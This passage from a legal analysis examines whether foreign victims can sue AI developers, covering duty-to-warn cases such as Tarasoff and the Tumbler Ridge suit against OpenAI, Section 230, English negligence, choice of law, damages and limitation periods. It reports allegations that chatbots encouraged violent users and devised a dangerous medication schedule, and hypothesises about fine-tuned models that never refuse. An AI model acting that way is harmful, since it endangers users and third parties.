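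If another business built the model into its app, the developer may resemble a component maker. A component maker is generally liable if the component is defective, or if it took a substantial part in fitting the component into the finished product and doing so made the product defective. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let the claims against Google continue partly on this basis, because Google had allegedly contributed technology and staff to Character.AI. A developer that only sells access to a sound model, and tells the buyer about its weaknesses, has a much better defence.

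The law is least settled when a developer releases its model's weights. Product liability normally applies to companies that distribute products commercially, and a developer might argue that free files on the internet are more like a published book. The victim could answer that the developer gives the model away for business reasons, such as attracting programmers.

### When a user attacks somebody else

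American law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's crime. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), about a coach who had abused teenage athletes, the California Supreme Court explained that a defendant who did not create the danger has a duty to protect the victim only if an exception applies, usually because the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. If one does, judges use the *Rowland* considerations to decide whether to limit the duty.

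The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar briefly and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her two months later. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or by professional standards should recognise, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning the victim or calling the police.

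The same court soon limited the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy who had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because the boy had threatened a large group rather than an identifiable victim. If the conversations that OpenAI's reviewers read did not point to the school or to anyone in it, *Thompson* would be a serious obstacle for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs.

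The plaintiffs also have to explain why a software company is like a therapist. Some users confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist, and OpenAI can read what they write and end their access. But OpenAI has no professional training in predicting violence, and if it had a broad duty to report users, police would visit the homes of many people who were writing fiction or venting. A narrow duty would avoid most of those visits. It might apply only when trained staff had reviewed the account and concluded that the threat was credible, as the plaintiffs allege happened.

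OpenAI's practice of reviewing accounts might itself create a duty, since a person who undertakes to protect others must do it carefully. But courts usually require that the undertaking increased the risk or that somebody relied on it, and nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew that OpenAI was reviewing accounts.

OpenAI has made a similar defence over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. The argument that it could not have known is weaker for the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

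Plaintiffs can avoid much of the difficulty by basing their claim on what the chatbot did rather than what the company failed to report. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station had offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach the disc jockey forced another motorist off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station without requiring a special relationship, because the station's broadcasts had created the danger. A chatbot that encourages a user's violent plan, or helps refine it, arguably creates a danger in a similar way, though it addresses one person rather than a radio audience.

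Another route is negligent entrustment, which covers giving a dangerous thing to someone known to be likely to misuse it. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the complaint of the woman whose former partner allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her, lists this claim first. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked until a further hearing, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. The order was temporary and did not decide whether OpenAI owed her damages, but it shows that the operator of a hosted model can easily protect a particular stranger once someone identifies the danger.

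A developer that has released its weights cannot block anyone from using the model and has no relationship with the people who download it. Its position is closer to a gun maker's. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people shot with illegally obtained handguns accused the manufacturers of careless marketing. New York's highest court found no duty, because too many people came between a manufacturer and a shooting and the potential liability was enormous. A victim of an altered open model would have to focus their claim on the developer's decision to release it and on what the developer's tests had shown beforehand.

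### Section 230 and free speech

Even if a duty exists, Section 230 may prevent a claim that treats the company as the publisher of what someone else wrote. Judges look at what the alleged duty would require the company to do, so relabelling a complaint about users' posts as one about design rarely works. In *Doe v. Snap, Inc.* (2025), Judge Paul Wallace dismissed a Delaware mother's claims against Snap, Apple and Verizon after a man used Snapchat to contact her ten-year-old daughter, whom he later raped. She had pleaded thirteen claims, including design defect, but Wallace thought they all alleged, in substance, a failure to monitor or block the man's communications.

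A design claim can succeed if the harm does not depend on what other users wrote. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents claimed that a Snapchat filter showing a driver's speed had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. The Ninth Circuit let the case continue because Snap had made the filter itself.

Foreign victims lost the most important recent case. Two Rohingya women sued Meta for at least $150 billion, alleging that Facebook's algorithm promoted hatred that led to attacks on their villages in Myanmar. Judge Ryan Nelson (2026), in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, held for the Ninth Circuit that choosing which posts to show people is publishing, which Section 230 protects. Facebook had given its users something like a blank text box, and the users wrote the posts. The women also argued that Myanmar's law, which has no equivalent of Section 230, should apply to this issue. Nelson assumed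 that this was possible but found that they had not shown that Myanmar had any law on the liability of social media companies. In a separate opinion, he wrote that foreign law could never displace Section 230 in such a case.

All three judges wrote or joined opinions saying that the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions had stretched Section 230 too far. The law professor Eric Goldman accused them of seeking out the issue, since the trial judge had dismissed the case as filed too late (*Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*). The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

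Since a chatbot writes its own replies, a developer relying on Section 230 would have to argue that the model only recombines what other people wrote in their prompts and in its training data. That argument is plausible when a chatbot copies a passage from a website, but much less so when it composes advice for one person. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. It is hard to name anyone else who provided that schedule. No appeals court appears to have decided the issue, and Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*.

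In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* that Section 230 gives companies a defence to liability but no right to avoid being sued. The case arose from thousands of suits over social media addiction. Meta had lost part of its motion to dismiss and wanted to appeal immediately. Under the ruling, it had to wait for a final judgment unless the trial judge permitted an earlier appeal. The digital rights group EFF called this result absurd and contrary to the statute's purpose.

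The ruling did not narrow what Section 230 covers, and a trial judge can still dismiss a case under it at the outset. But if the judge refuses, a developer in a Californian federal court will usually have to go through discovery and perhaps a trial before it can appeal. This helps foreign victims considerably if what they mainly lack is information. The ruling does not bind state courts, and in Delaware, Wallace had described Section 230 as immunity from suit.

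Developers also invoke the First Amendment. In 1988 a California appeals court used it to reject a claim that Ozzy Osbourne's songs had led a 19-year-old to kill himself. Conway accepted in *Garcia* that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. Even if it is, the court in *Weirum* held that the First Amendment does not excuse causing physical injury by words, which helps the victims. The Osbourne case is also quite different from one about a chatbot's reply to someone who has just described his plans, because the songs were recorded for the public. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University has told the court that OpenAI cannot use free speech as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

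The two defences are hard to combine, because a developer that claims the chatbot's words as its own protected expression weakens its argument that somebody else provided them. Relying on the users' right to listen, as Character Technologies did, avoids some of this problem.

### The English approach

English courts decide whether a duty of care exists by following established categories and extending them gradually, by analogy, rather than by applying a general duty to avoid causing foreseeable harm. The UK Supreme Court explained this in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), a case in which police officers making an arrest had knocked over an elderly passer-by. An injured chatbot user has a good analogy in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). A woman said she had fallen ill after finding a decomposed snail in her ginger beer, and the House of Lords held that a manufacturer can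 owe a duty to a consumer who bought nothing from it directly.

A stranger attacked by a user has a harder case. English law generally imposes no liability for failing to prevent someone else's wrong. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales* (2015), a woman told an emergency operator that her former partner was threatening to kill her, and he killed her before the police arrived. The UK Supreme Court held that the police owed her no duty of care in negligence. English law also has no real equivalent of *Tarasoff*. In *Palmer v Tees Health Authority* (1999), a psychiatric patient murdered a four-year-old girl, and her mother's claim against the health authority failed because nobody could have identified the girl as his victim in advance.

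There are exceptions. A defendant may be liable if it had control over the wrongdoer, as the Home Office did over the young offenders in the yacht case, or if it had accepted responsibility for protecting the victim. It may also be liable if it created a source of danger that other people could foreseeably set off. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), Lord Goff recognised this exception but thought it did not cover the owners of an empty cinema that vandals had burned down, because they had no reason to expect a fire.

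English courts often ask whether the defendant made things worse or merely failed to help. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's decision not to call the police would look like a failure to help. If ChatGPT had encouraged the shooter or improved her plan, OpenAI would arguably have made things worse. The chat logs that Judge Corley has ordered OpenAI to release might therefore matter more in England than the argument among its staff.

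Strict liability is less useful to claimants in England than in California. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods and electricity, and lawyers doubt that it also covers software used over the internet. A car containing a dangerous AI system would count as a product, but a chatbot on its own may not.

### A ship on a beach in Bangladesh

The closest English precedent for releasing a model for others to use is *Begum v Maran (UK) Ltd* (2021). Khalil Mollah fell to his death in 2018 while taking apart an old oil tanker near Chattogram, where yards run ships onto the beach at high tide and workers with little protective equipment cut them up by hand. Maran, an English company, had arranged the tanker's sale to an intermediary, which paid more than $16 million and passed the ship on to the yard.

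Mollah's widow, Hamida Begum, sued Maran in England. Maran argued that it had sold a sound ship, had no control over the yard and was not responsible for its working methods. The Court of Appeal allowed her claim to go to trial, without deciding whether Maran owed a duty. Lord Justice Coulson thought it arguable that Maran had created the danger by sending the ship to Bangladesh, knowing how workers there would break it up. The contract required the buyer to choose a yard with safe methods, but arguably everyone involved expected the buyer to ignore this. Maran could have insisted on a safer yard and accepted a lower price.

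Someone harmed by an open model could make a similar argument. Suppose Stability AI released an image model after its own tests showed that people could easily use it to make sexual pictures of children, and relied on a licence that forbade this. Like Maran, the company would have chosen to give up control, knowing the likely result and trusting a contract term it could not enforce. It could also have acted more safely by removing certain images from the training data or offering the model only as a service.

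The analogy is weaker in other respects. Maran allegedly knew what would happen to one ship on one stretch of coast and which small group of workers would be in danger, whereas a developer knows only that some of its millions of users will do harm somewhere. Nobody would have lost much if Maran had refused to sell the tanker to such a yard, because it was going to be scrapped anyway, but refusing to release a model deprives researchers, small companies and everyone else who would have used it properly. Mollah died during ordinary work at the yard, while many people harmed through AI are victims of deliberate crimes, for which English courts are slower to hold anyone but the criminal responsible.

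The comparison understates the developer's responsibility for a hosted model. OpenAI runs the model during every conversation and can stop at any time, whereas Maran had no control over the ship once it had gone.

### Does it matter that the victim is abroad?

No American or English court appears to have rejected a duty of care in negligence simply because the victim was in another country. Mollah died in Bangladesh and the villagers lived beside a mine in Zambia, but the English judges focused on what the companies had known and done. In *Doe 1 v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Meta owed a duty.

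Foreign victims have often lost because of statutes that would have defeated Americans too, such as Section 230. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused American gun companies of helping traffickers arm its drug cartels. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit because a 2005 law protects the gun industry from most claims over crimes committed with its products, not because the shootings happened in Mexico.

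However, a statute that creates liability may not cover harm abroad. In *Allen v Depuy* (2014), patients from countries such as New Zealand and South Africa sued an English manufacturer over defective hip implants. The High Court held that the Consumer Protection Act did not cover people with no connection to Europe if the product was supplied and the injury happened outside Europe. The patients could still claim under other law, but they could not rely on English strict liability.

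Distance may also affect what a developer should have foreseen. A company that offers a chatbot in Burmese can expect people in Myanmar to use it, and reasonable care might then require safety tests in Burmese. It would be harder to blame a developer that had blocked access from the country if someone got around the block by disguising their location.

### Proving that the model caused the harm

A victim who proves that the developer owed her a duty and breached it still has to prove that the breach caused her injury. Suppose a Californian developer releases a model's weights. A company in Singapore fine-tunes the model, training it further on new examples, and sells it as a chatbot that never refuses a request. A man in Manila asks the chatbot how to burn down a rival's shop. He follows its advice, and the fire badly injures the owner, who sues the developer in California.

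The developer will argue that the man could have found the same advice with a search engine or another chatbot. In California, the owner has to prove that the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in causing her injuries, which it normally isn't if the same harm would have happened anyway. An English court would ask whether it is more likely than not that she would have escaped injury if the developer had taken proper care. A claim based only on general information about fires would probably fail, because that information is easy to find. Her claim would be stronger if the man had searched elsewhere without success, or if the chatbot had solved a particular problem with his plan. It would also be stronger if he had hesitated and the chatbot had talked him out of his doubts, because encouragement may be harder to replace than information.

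The developer will probably blame the company in Singapore. A later act by someone else does not automatically free the first defendant from liability, and in California even a crime may not if it was reasonably foreseeable. Developers know that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, often cheaply. But the owner would have to show that a reasonable developer would have withheld the weights or made the safeguards harder to remove, and that this would have made a difference.

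Open weights give her one advantage here, because if the original files are still available, experts can put the man's questions to the original and altered versions many times and compare the answers. If the original nearly always refuses and the altered version nearly always helps, the fine-tuning is probably to blame. If both help, the developer's argument that the fine-tuning was to blame fails.

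This comparison requires a record of what the man asked. The Singaporean company may have kept no logs, and if he had run the model on his own laptop and then destroyed the laptop, there might be nothing to recover. The operator of a hosted model usually has more records, though it may delete conversations after a set period. A company that destroys records once it expects a lawsuit risks a judge or jury inferring that they would have hurt its case, but routine deletion before then is usually safe. If a foreign victim takes a year to find an American lawyer, the records may already have been deleted.

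Without logs, she might not know which developer's model he had used. California's Supreme Court relaxed the rules for a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). A woman whose cancer came from a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy could not identify the manufacturer, so the court allowed her to sue the main producers, each liable in proportion to its share of the market. This approach worked because the producers had all used the same formula. Chatbots differ in what they refuse and how they answer, so a court would be unlikely to make every developer pay a share for a conversation that only one of their models could have had.

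## Which country's law decides the claim and the damages?

If the shop owner in Manila sued the developer in California, Philippine law might still decide part of her case. A court always follows its own procedure, but it may have to apply the rules on liability, damages and deadlines of the country where the injury happened. Each side then usually hires an expert, such as a retired judge from that country, to explain its law.

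### The English rule

English courts use the EU's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007*, known as Rome II, to decide which country's law governs a tort claim. Britain kept the regulation with small changes after leaving the EU. Under Article 4, courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, even if the defendant acted somewhere else. If a chatbot designed in London injures a user in Nairobi, Kenyan law will usually govern her claim.

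The general rule has two exceptions. If the victim and the defendant live in the same country, that country's law applies. If the wrong is "manifestly more closely connected" with another country, for example because the parties already had a contract under that country's law, the law of that other country applies. The user in Nairobi could use the second exception to argue that English law applies because every important decision was made in London. She would probably fail, because the general rule already covers cases where the defendant acted in another country.

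Article 5 has a separate rule for defective products. The court looks first to the law of the country where the victim lives, and applies it if the product was on sale there. A maker that could not reasonably have foreseen sales in that country can rely on the law of its own country instead. This rule could help some victims of AI, if a court accepts that a model is a product. A new EU directive on defective products, which covers software, takes effect on 9 December 2026. Someone in Spain injured by a British company's software could then sue in England and rely on Spanish strict liability, although English strict liability might not cover the software.

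Article 7 lets victims of environmental damage choose between the law of the place where the damage occurred and the law of the place where the event that caused it took place, but people hurt by a chatbot do not have this choice.

Under Article 15 of Rome II, the law that governs the claim also determines the amount of damages, who can claim them and the deadline for suing. The older rules applied in *Harding v Wealands* (2006), where an Englishman had been paralysed in a car accident in New South Wales. The House of Lords treated the calculation of damages as a matter of procedure, so the Australian state's limits did not apply and he recovered damages on the English scale. Rome II changed this significantly by requiring a court that applies foreign law to a claim to apply that law's limits on damages too. Foreign victims who sue in England therefore get English judges, lawyers and disclosure,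 but their damages are usually what they would have got at home.

### The Mariana dam

The claim against the mining company BHP over a dam collapse in Brazil shows that foreign law can also help victims. The Fundão dam, near the town of Mariana, held waste from an iron ore mine. It collapsed on 5 November 2015 and released about 40 million cubic metres of waste, which killed 19 people, destroyed the village of Bento Rodrigues and polluted the River Doce all the way to the sea (Taylor, 2025, *High Court rules that BHP is liable for the collapse of the Fundão Dam*). A Brazilian company, Samarco, owned and ran the mine. BHP owned half of Samarco through a chain of subsidiaries, and the Brazilian mining company Vale owned the other half.

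Victims brought class actions and thousands of individual claims in Brazil. About 200,000 of them also sued BHP in England, according to Ashurst's *Mass tort claims in England*. Serle Court's *Município de Mariana v BHP* reports that the group later grew to more than 620,000 people, businesses, municipalities and other bodies. Their claims were valued at about £36 billion, according to Sidley's *English High Court Finds BHP Liable in Landmark £36 Billion Fundão Dam* (2025).

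A High Court judge struck out the case in 2020, partly because so much related litigation was already under way in Brazil. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2022. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the court found that the claimants had a legitimate interest in suing BHP in England and that practical obstacles in Brazil would have stifled their access to justice.

On 14 November 2025, after a 12-week trial, Mrs Justice O'Farrell found BHP liable on two grounds under Brazilian law. Both sides had agreed that Brazilian law applied, according to Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse*.

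The first was Brazil's environmental law, which requires a "polluter" to repair or pay for damage whether or not it was careless. Linklaters' *English High Court rules in claimants favour in Brazilian dam liability judgment* explains that BHP counted as a polluter because it and Vale were Samarco's controlling shareholders and its directing mind. The second was negligence under the Brazilian Civil Code. Hill Dickinson's *English High Court holds BHP liable for Brazilian environmental law breach* reports that O'Farrell found that the dam collapsed because its structure was unstable, and that a proper assessment would have revealed the danger.

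The first ground made the claimants' task much easier than it would have been under English law. BHP's control of Samarco was enough to make it liable under Brazil's environmental law, whereas the Zambian villagers who sued Vedanta had to argue that the parent company took part in running the mine and was careless. O'Farrell also found BHP negligent, so the Brazilians might have won under English law too, but they would have faced a harder argument about whether BHP owed them a duty of care.

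The judgment did not award any damages. According to Hausfeld's *Landmark ruling against BHP over Brazil's Mariana dam disaster*, BHP said it would seek permission to appeal, and the court scheduled a second phase, on causation and the amount of damages, to start in October 2026. A third phase might follow, in which individuals would have to prove their own losses. Some victims had signed waivers when they joined compensation schemes in Brazil, which may reduce what they can recover in England.

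### California's three steps

California courts do not automatically apply the law of the place of injury. The California Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Reich v. Purcell* (1967). A Californian driver had collided in Missouri with a car carrying a family from Ohio, killing the mother and one of her sons. Missouri limited damages for a death to $25,000, while Ohio and California had no limit. The two sides agreed that, without the limit, the claim for the mother's death was worth $55,000. The court refused to apply the limit because Missouri had no real reason to protect a Californian from paying a family from Ohio.

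Judges now follow three steps, known as the governmental interest test:

1. They check whether the two places' laws differ on the point in dispute.
2. If the laws differ, they ask whether each place has a real interest in having its own law applied to this case. If only one does, its law applies.
3. If both do, they apply the law of the place whose interest would suffer more if the court ignored its law.

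A court in California uses California law unless one side asks for foreign law in time and shows why the foreign country has an interest in the case. Judges apply the choice-of-law test separately to each disputed issue, so one country's law may decide whether a company was negligent and another's how much it pays. They are not supposed to ask which law is better. Federal courts in California use the same test for ordinary tort claims, so it will apply to the Tumbler Ridge cases if they stay there.

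### What a Canadian's injury is worth in California

The Tumbler Ridge families' lawyers gave Canada's limits on damages as a reason for suing in California. The most important limit comes from *Andrews v. Grand & Toy* (1978), in which Canada's Supreme Court held that damages for pain, suffering and loss of enjoyment of life should not normally exceed C$100,000. Inflation has since raised the limit to roughly C$480,000, or about US$350,000. It does not apply to compensation for medical care or lost earnings, which can total many millions of dollars.

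The rules on deaths are harsher. British Columbia's Family Compensation Act lets a dead person's spouse, parents and children claim their financial losses, such as the income the person would have provided, but not damages for grief or the loss of the person's company. Parents rarely depend on a child's income, so they may recover little more than funeral costs. California's wrongful death law also excludes grief but compensates parents for losing a child's love and companionship, usually without a limit.

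The illustrative figures in the table below show how much this could matter. They exclude punitive damages and assume that both courts would award a badly injured child the same amount for care and lost earnings. The Californian awards for other losses are guesses at what a sympathetic jury might choose.

| | British Columbia's law | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Injured child: care and lost earnings | $8,000,000 | $8,000,000 |
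| Injured child: pain and suffering | $350,000 | $10,000,000 |
| **Injured child: total** | **$8,350,000** | **$18,000,000** |
| **Parents of a child who was killed** | **$20,000** | **$5,000,000** |

On these figures, an injured child would receive a little over twice as much under Californian law as under British Columbia's, and bereaved parents 250 times as much. A lawyer working for a share of the award could afford to take the child's case under either law, but not the parents' case under British Columbia's.

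Suing in California helps with this only if the court also applies Californian law to the damages. The families' best precedent is the California Supreme Court's *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974). Antonio Hurtado, who lived in Mexico, died in a collision near Sacramento while visiting California. His widow and children, also in Mexico, sued the two Californian drivers. Mexican law would have limited the family's damages to $1,946.72.

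The court applied Californian law. It reasoned that a country limits damages to protect its own defendants from ruinous awards, not to reduce what its own bereaved families receive. No defendant was Mexican, so Mexico had nothing to gain from having its limit applied. California had an interest in deterring Californians from carelessly killing people within the state, and unlimited damages deter more effectively.

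The families would have a strong case for Californian damages if *Hurtado* were the only precedent, because OpenAI is also a Californian defendant and they say it made its worst mistake at its headquarters. But their case differs from *Hurtado* because Antonio Hurtado died in California, while the people of Tumbler Ridge were harmed in British Columbia, where they lived.

The choice of law can greatly affect damages. In *Hernandez v. Burger* (1980), a Californian driver had hit Ismael Hernandez, a Mexican, in Baja California. The driver admitted liability, and both sides agreed that Hernandez would have received substantially more under Californian law, but the California Court of Appeal applied Mexico's limit of $2,000. The court reasoned that California had no interest in deterring careless driving in Mexico, and that Mexico might want to limit damages to encourage American tourists.

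Hernandez's injury and the driver's carelessness both happened in Mexico. The Tumbler Ridge families can answer that OpenAI's carelessness happened in San Francisco, and that California's interest in deterring it is therefore as strong as it was in *Hurtado*.

OpenAI would rely more on the California Supreme Court's *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). In 1957 Terry McCann watched workers cover a boiler at an Oklahoma refinery with insulation that allegedly contained asbestos. He later moved to California and learned in 2005 that he had mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. He sued Foster Wheeler, the New York company that had designed the boiler. Oklahoma barred such claims ten years after construction finished, but California did not.

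The court applied Oklahoma's law, for two reasons that would help OpenAI. First, it confined part of *Hurtado* to private motorists. A state that limits businesses' liability usually wants to attract outside companies as well as protect local ones, so Oklahoma had an interest in protecting Foster Wheeler, a New York company. OpenAI could say the same about Canada, where it sells subscriptions. Second, the court thought Oklahoma's interest was not weakened by the fact that Foster Wheeler had designed and built the boiler in New York. OpenAI could argue that designing ChatGPT in San Francisco does not weaken British Columbia's interest.

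Both arguments have good replies. The Canadian judges who created the limit in 1978 did so because they thought money could not really make up for such losses and worried about the burden that very large awards would place on society, not because they wanted to attract foreign companies. A payment by a Californian company would add little to that burden in Canada. And McCann's claim was connected to California only because he had moved there, while nobody asked the court to apply the law of New York, where the design work took place. The court said that California's interest would normally prevail if a company's conduct in California had exposed people to danger.

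The families therefore seem more likely than not to get damages under Californian law for OpenAI's failure to report the shooter. The bereaved parents have a slightly harder argument than Maya Gebala, because British Columbia's wrongful death law defines which losses a relative can claim as well as limiting the award. The court in *Hurtado* also recognised that a state has an interest in how its own residents are compensated. The provincial government is suing OpenAI too, so it is unlikely to tell the judge it wants to protect the company from large awards. That may carry some weight, but judges look for a government's interest mainly in its laws.

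A judge may also treat punitive damages separately from compensation. In *Hernandez v. Aeronaves De Mexico, SA* (N.D. Cal. 1984), a case about a domestic Mexican flight, a federal court in San Francisco refused to apply Mexico's limit on compensation and then considered punitive damages on their own. Since punitive damages exist to punish and deter, the place where the company made its decision should matter even more for them.

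Canadian law also varies by province. Alice Carrier died in Quebec, where the law allows parents some compensation for grief, so her mother would lose less than the Tumbler Ridge parents if a Californian judge applied the law of the place of death. If OpenAI were a London company and the Tumbler Ridge families had sued it in England, they would have had much less room to argue about which law applied, because Articles 4 and 15 of Rome II would normally have required the judge to apply British Columbia's limits on damages.

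### The Rohingya and Burmese law

The Canadian families want Californian law to apply, but the two Rohingya women who sued Meta in California wanted the law of Myanmar to apply instead of Section 230. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar.

The women alleged in their complaint that Meta had arranged for phones sold in Myanmar to come with Facebook already installed. They also alleged that from 2009 Facebook's recommendation system promoted posts that provoked a reaction, because these kept people on the site and sold more advertising. In Judge Nelson's example, a Rohingya recipe for fish curry attracts little attention, while a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy attracts angry comments. Facebook then shows the false story to more people, and its writer learns to post more like it.

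The argument about Burmese law failed at the second step of California's test. The United States had a clear interest in applying Section 230, so the women had to show that Myanmar had a real interest in holding Meta liable. Their expert cited the country's common law of torts, a 2004 statute on electronic transactions and a 2013 statute on telecommunications. But he admitted he could find no Burmese case about a social media company, and neither statute covered such a company's liability for its users' posts. Nelson accepted that Myanmar wanted to protect its people, but said this interest was "insufficiently incorporated into the positive law of the country".

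That is a demanding standard. Common-law judges regularly apply general negligence rules to industries that no earlier case has mentioned, and Californian judges are now doing so with chatbots. If a country has a general law of torts and no immunity for internet companies, its law arguably covers Facebook. A Canadian could probably find a relevant precedent, but the standard is hardest to meet for people from countries with weak courts and few published decisions, who may have the most reason to sue abroad.

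The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that the women had sued too late under a two-year limit and dismissed their suit. According to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*, they sued about three years after a report commissioned by Facebook concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people using its site to incite violence. The appeal judges upheld the dismissal because of Section 230 and did not say whether Gonzalez Rogers was right about the deadline.

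No decision on the women's request for a rehearing by the full court appears to have been reported. The Ninth Circuit still treated the ruling against them as good law in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), issued on 3 November. The plaintiff in that case, a victim of sex trafficking, said that Instagram lacked an adequate way to report traffickers, and the judges held that Section 230 did not bar this part of her claim. The Rohingya women had complained that people could post on Facebook in Burmese but could report a post only in English. That argument might have helped them, but they lost the chance to rely on it because their lawyers hardly mentioned it on appeal. A later victim could make the same complaint about a company that offers its product in a language but takes no safety reports in it.

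Lawyers for Rohingya living outside the United States announced a parallel claim in December 2021, in a letter to Facebook's London office. No English court appears to have ruled on it. Choice of law would be much less of a problem in England, because a judge there would normally apply Burmese law under Rome II, and Section 230 would not apply. But the claimants would first have to show that Facebook's British subsidiary had done something wrong, or find another way to bring the American parent before an English court.

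### How deadlines defeat claims

Foreign victims suing in California may have to meet two deadlines. California normally allows two years for a claim over an injury or death, with more time for children and for people who could not reasonably have discovered the cause earlier. But under a state law from 1872, if a claim arose in a foreign country and the deadline there has passed, it is also too late to sue in California. The law exempts people who were California citizens when the claim arose, which helps almost no foreign victims.

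Spain, for example, generally allows one year for a tort claim. If a chatbot user attacked someone in Madrid, the victim might have to sue in San Francisco within a year, although a Californian with the same injury would have two. She could argue that her claim arose in California because the developer made its mistakes there. The court in *McCann* accepted that the place where a claim arises can be debatable, but that case concerned a disease that appeared decades later in another state. Her argument would be weaker if the attack injured her immediately.

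In England, the deadline for suing normally comes from the law that governs the claim. This rule nearly defeated the claim of Hamida Begum, whose husband died breaking up a ship in Bangladesh. Bangladeshi law gave her one year to sue, and she had taken longer. Rome II gives victims of environmental damage a choice of law, and she tried to use it to choose English law, which has a longer deadline. The Court of Appeal rejected this because her husband had died from a fall, not pollution, but it let her argue that a one-year deadline would cause her undue hardship.

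Several hundred Iraqis who accused British soldiers of abuse had less success. Iraqi law gave them three years to sue. They argued that this period should not have run while an order of the occupying powers prevented them from suing British forces in Iraq. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2016 because they had sued in England, where nothing had prevented them from doing so earlier.

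A foreign deadline can also be longer than the English one. Pogust Goodhead's *'A Victory for Justice' as High Court rules BHP liable* (2025), an announcement by the claimants' lawyers, says that under O'Farrell's ruling victims of the Mariana dam collapse can bring claims until at least September 2029, almost 14 years after it happened. Most English tort claims expire after six years, and personal injury claims after three.

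In *Jalla v Shell* (2023), the claimants tried to avoid a six-year deadline for suing by arguing that the wrong had never stopped. On 20 December 2011, about 40,000 barrels of oil leaked over about six hours from Shell's Bonga field, 120 kilometres off Nigeria. Nigerians who said the oil had reached their land sued in England just under six years later. After the six years had passed, they tried to add a different Shell company to the case. This would have been too late if the six years had started when the oil reached the shore. They argued that because the oil was still on their land, Shell was committing a new nuisance, an unlawful interference with the use of land, every day until somebody removed it.

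The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lord Burrows explained that a nuisance continues only if the defendant keeps repeating the activity, or remains responsible for an ongoing state of affairs that causes the interference. A single leak with lasting effects is not a continuing nuisance. Otherwise, a person whose land flooded once could sue at any time until the water had gone, which would largely defeat the purpose of the deadline.

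The same distinction could matter for AI, although *Jalla* was about land. If someone uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a woman, and the pictures are still circulating ten years later, the developer could compare itself to Shell and argue that its part ended when its model produced them. A website that still hosts them would find that harder to argue. A developer that released its model's weights long ago would get less help from *Jalla* against a new victim, because her negligence claim would arise only when she was harmed.

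Short deadlines are especially dangerous for people harmed through AI because they may not know that AI played a part. A family might learn of a chatbot's role in an attack only when a court publishes the attacker's messages years later. California law might give them extra time because they could not have known. But if the deadline in their own country runs from the date of the attack, regardless of what the victims knew, their claim may have expired there, and California's 1872 law could then stop them from suing in San Francisco too.

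## Can victims sue in their own country and collect from the developer?

A judge who sends a case abroad assumes that the victims can sue there and that the developer will pay if it loses. Courts in Canada and Kenya have recently agreed to hear claims against Californian technology companies. Collecting is harder if the company keeps its money in California, because a Kenyan court cannot seize property there.

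### The newspapers' case in Ontario

Canadian news organisations sued OpenAI in Ontario in 2024 for training its models on their articles. OpenAI replied that it was not located in Ontario, did no business there and had done the training and copying elsewhere (Karadeglija, 2025, *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI cleared to go ahead in Ontario*). The company also argued that an American court should hear the case even if the Ontario court had jurisdiction.

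In November 2025 Justice Kimmel of Ontario's Superior Court rejected both arguments. A Canadian court presumes it has jurisdiction if the plaintiff shows one of several links with the province, such as that the defendant does business there or committed the wrong there. The defendant can then try to show that the link is too weak. Kimmel found that OpenAI did business in Ontario, although the evidence concerned only online activity. OpenAI's software collected data from Canadian websites, and the company advertised to people in Ontario, sold them services and used their prompts to improve its models.

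To move the case, OpenAI then had to show that an American court was clearly more appropriate. Lenczner Slaght's *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025), an account by the publishers' lawyers, quotes Kimmel as saying this "is not a matter of flipping a coin". She thought Canadian authors with claims under Canadian law should generally be able to bring them in Canada. She let the case continue against six OpenAI companies but dismissed it against four others, because plaintiffs have to show a link for each defendant.

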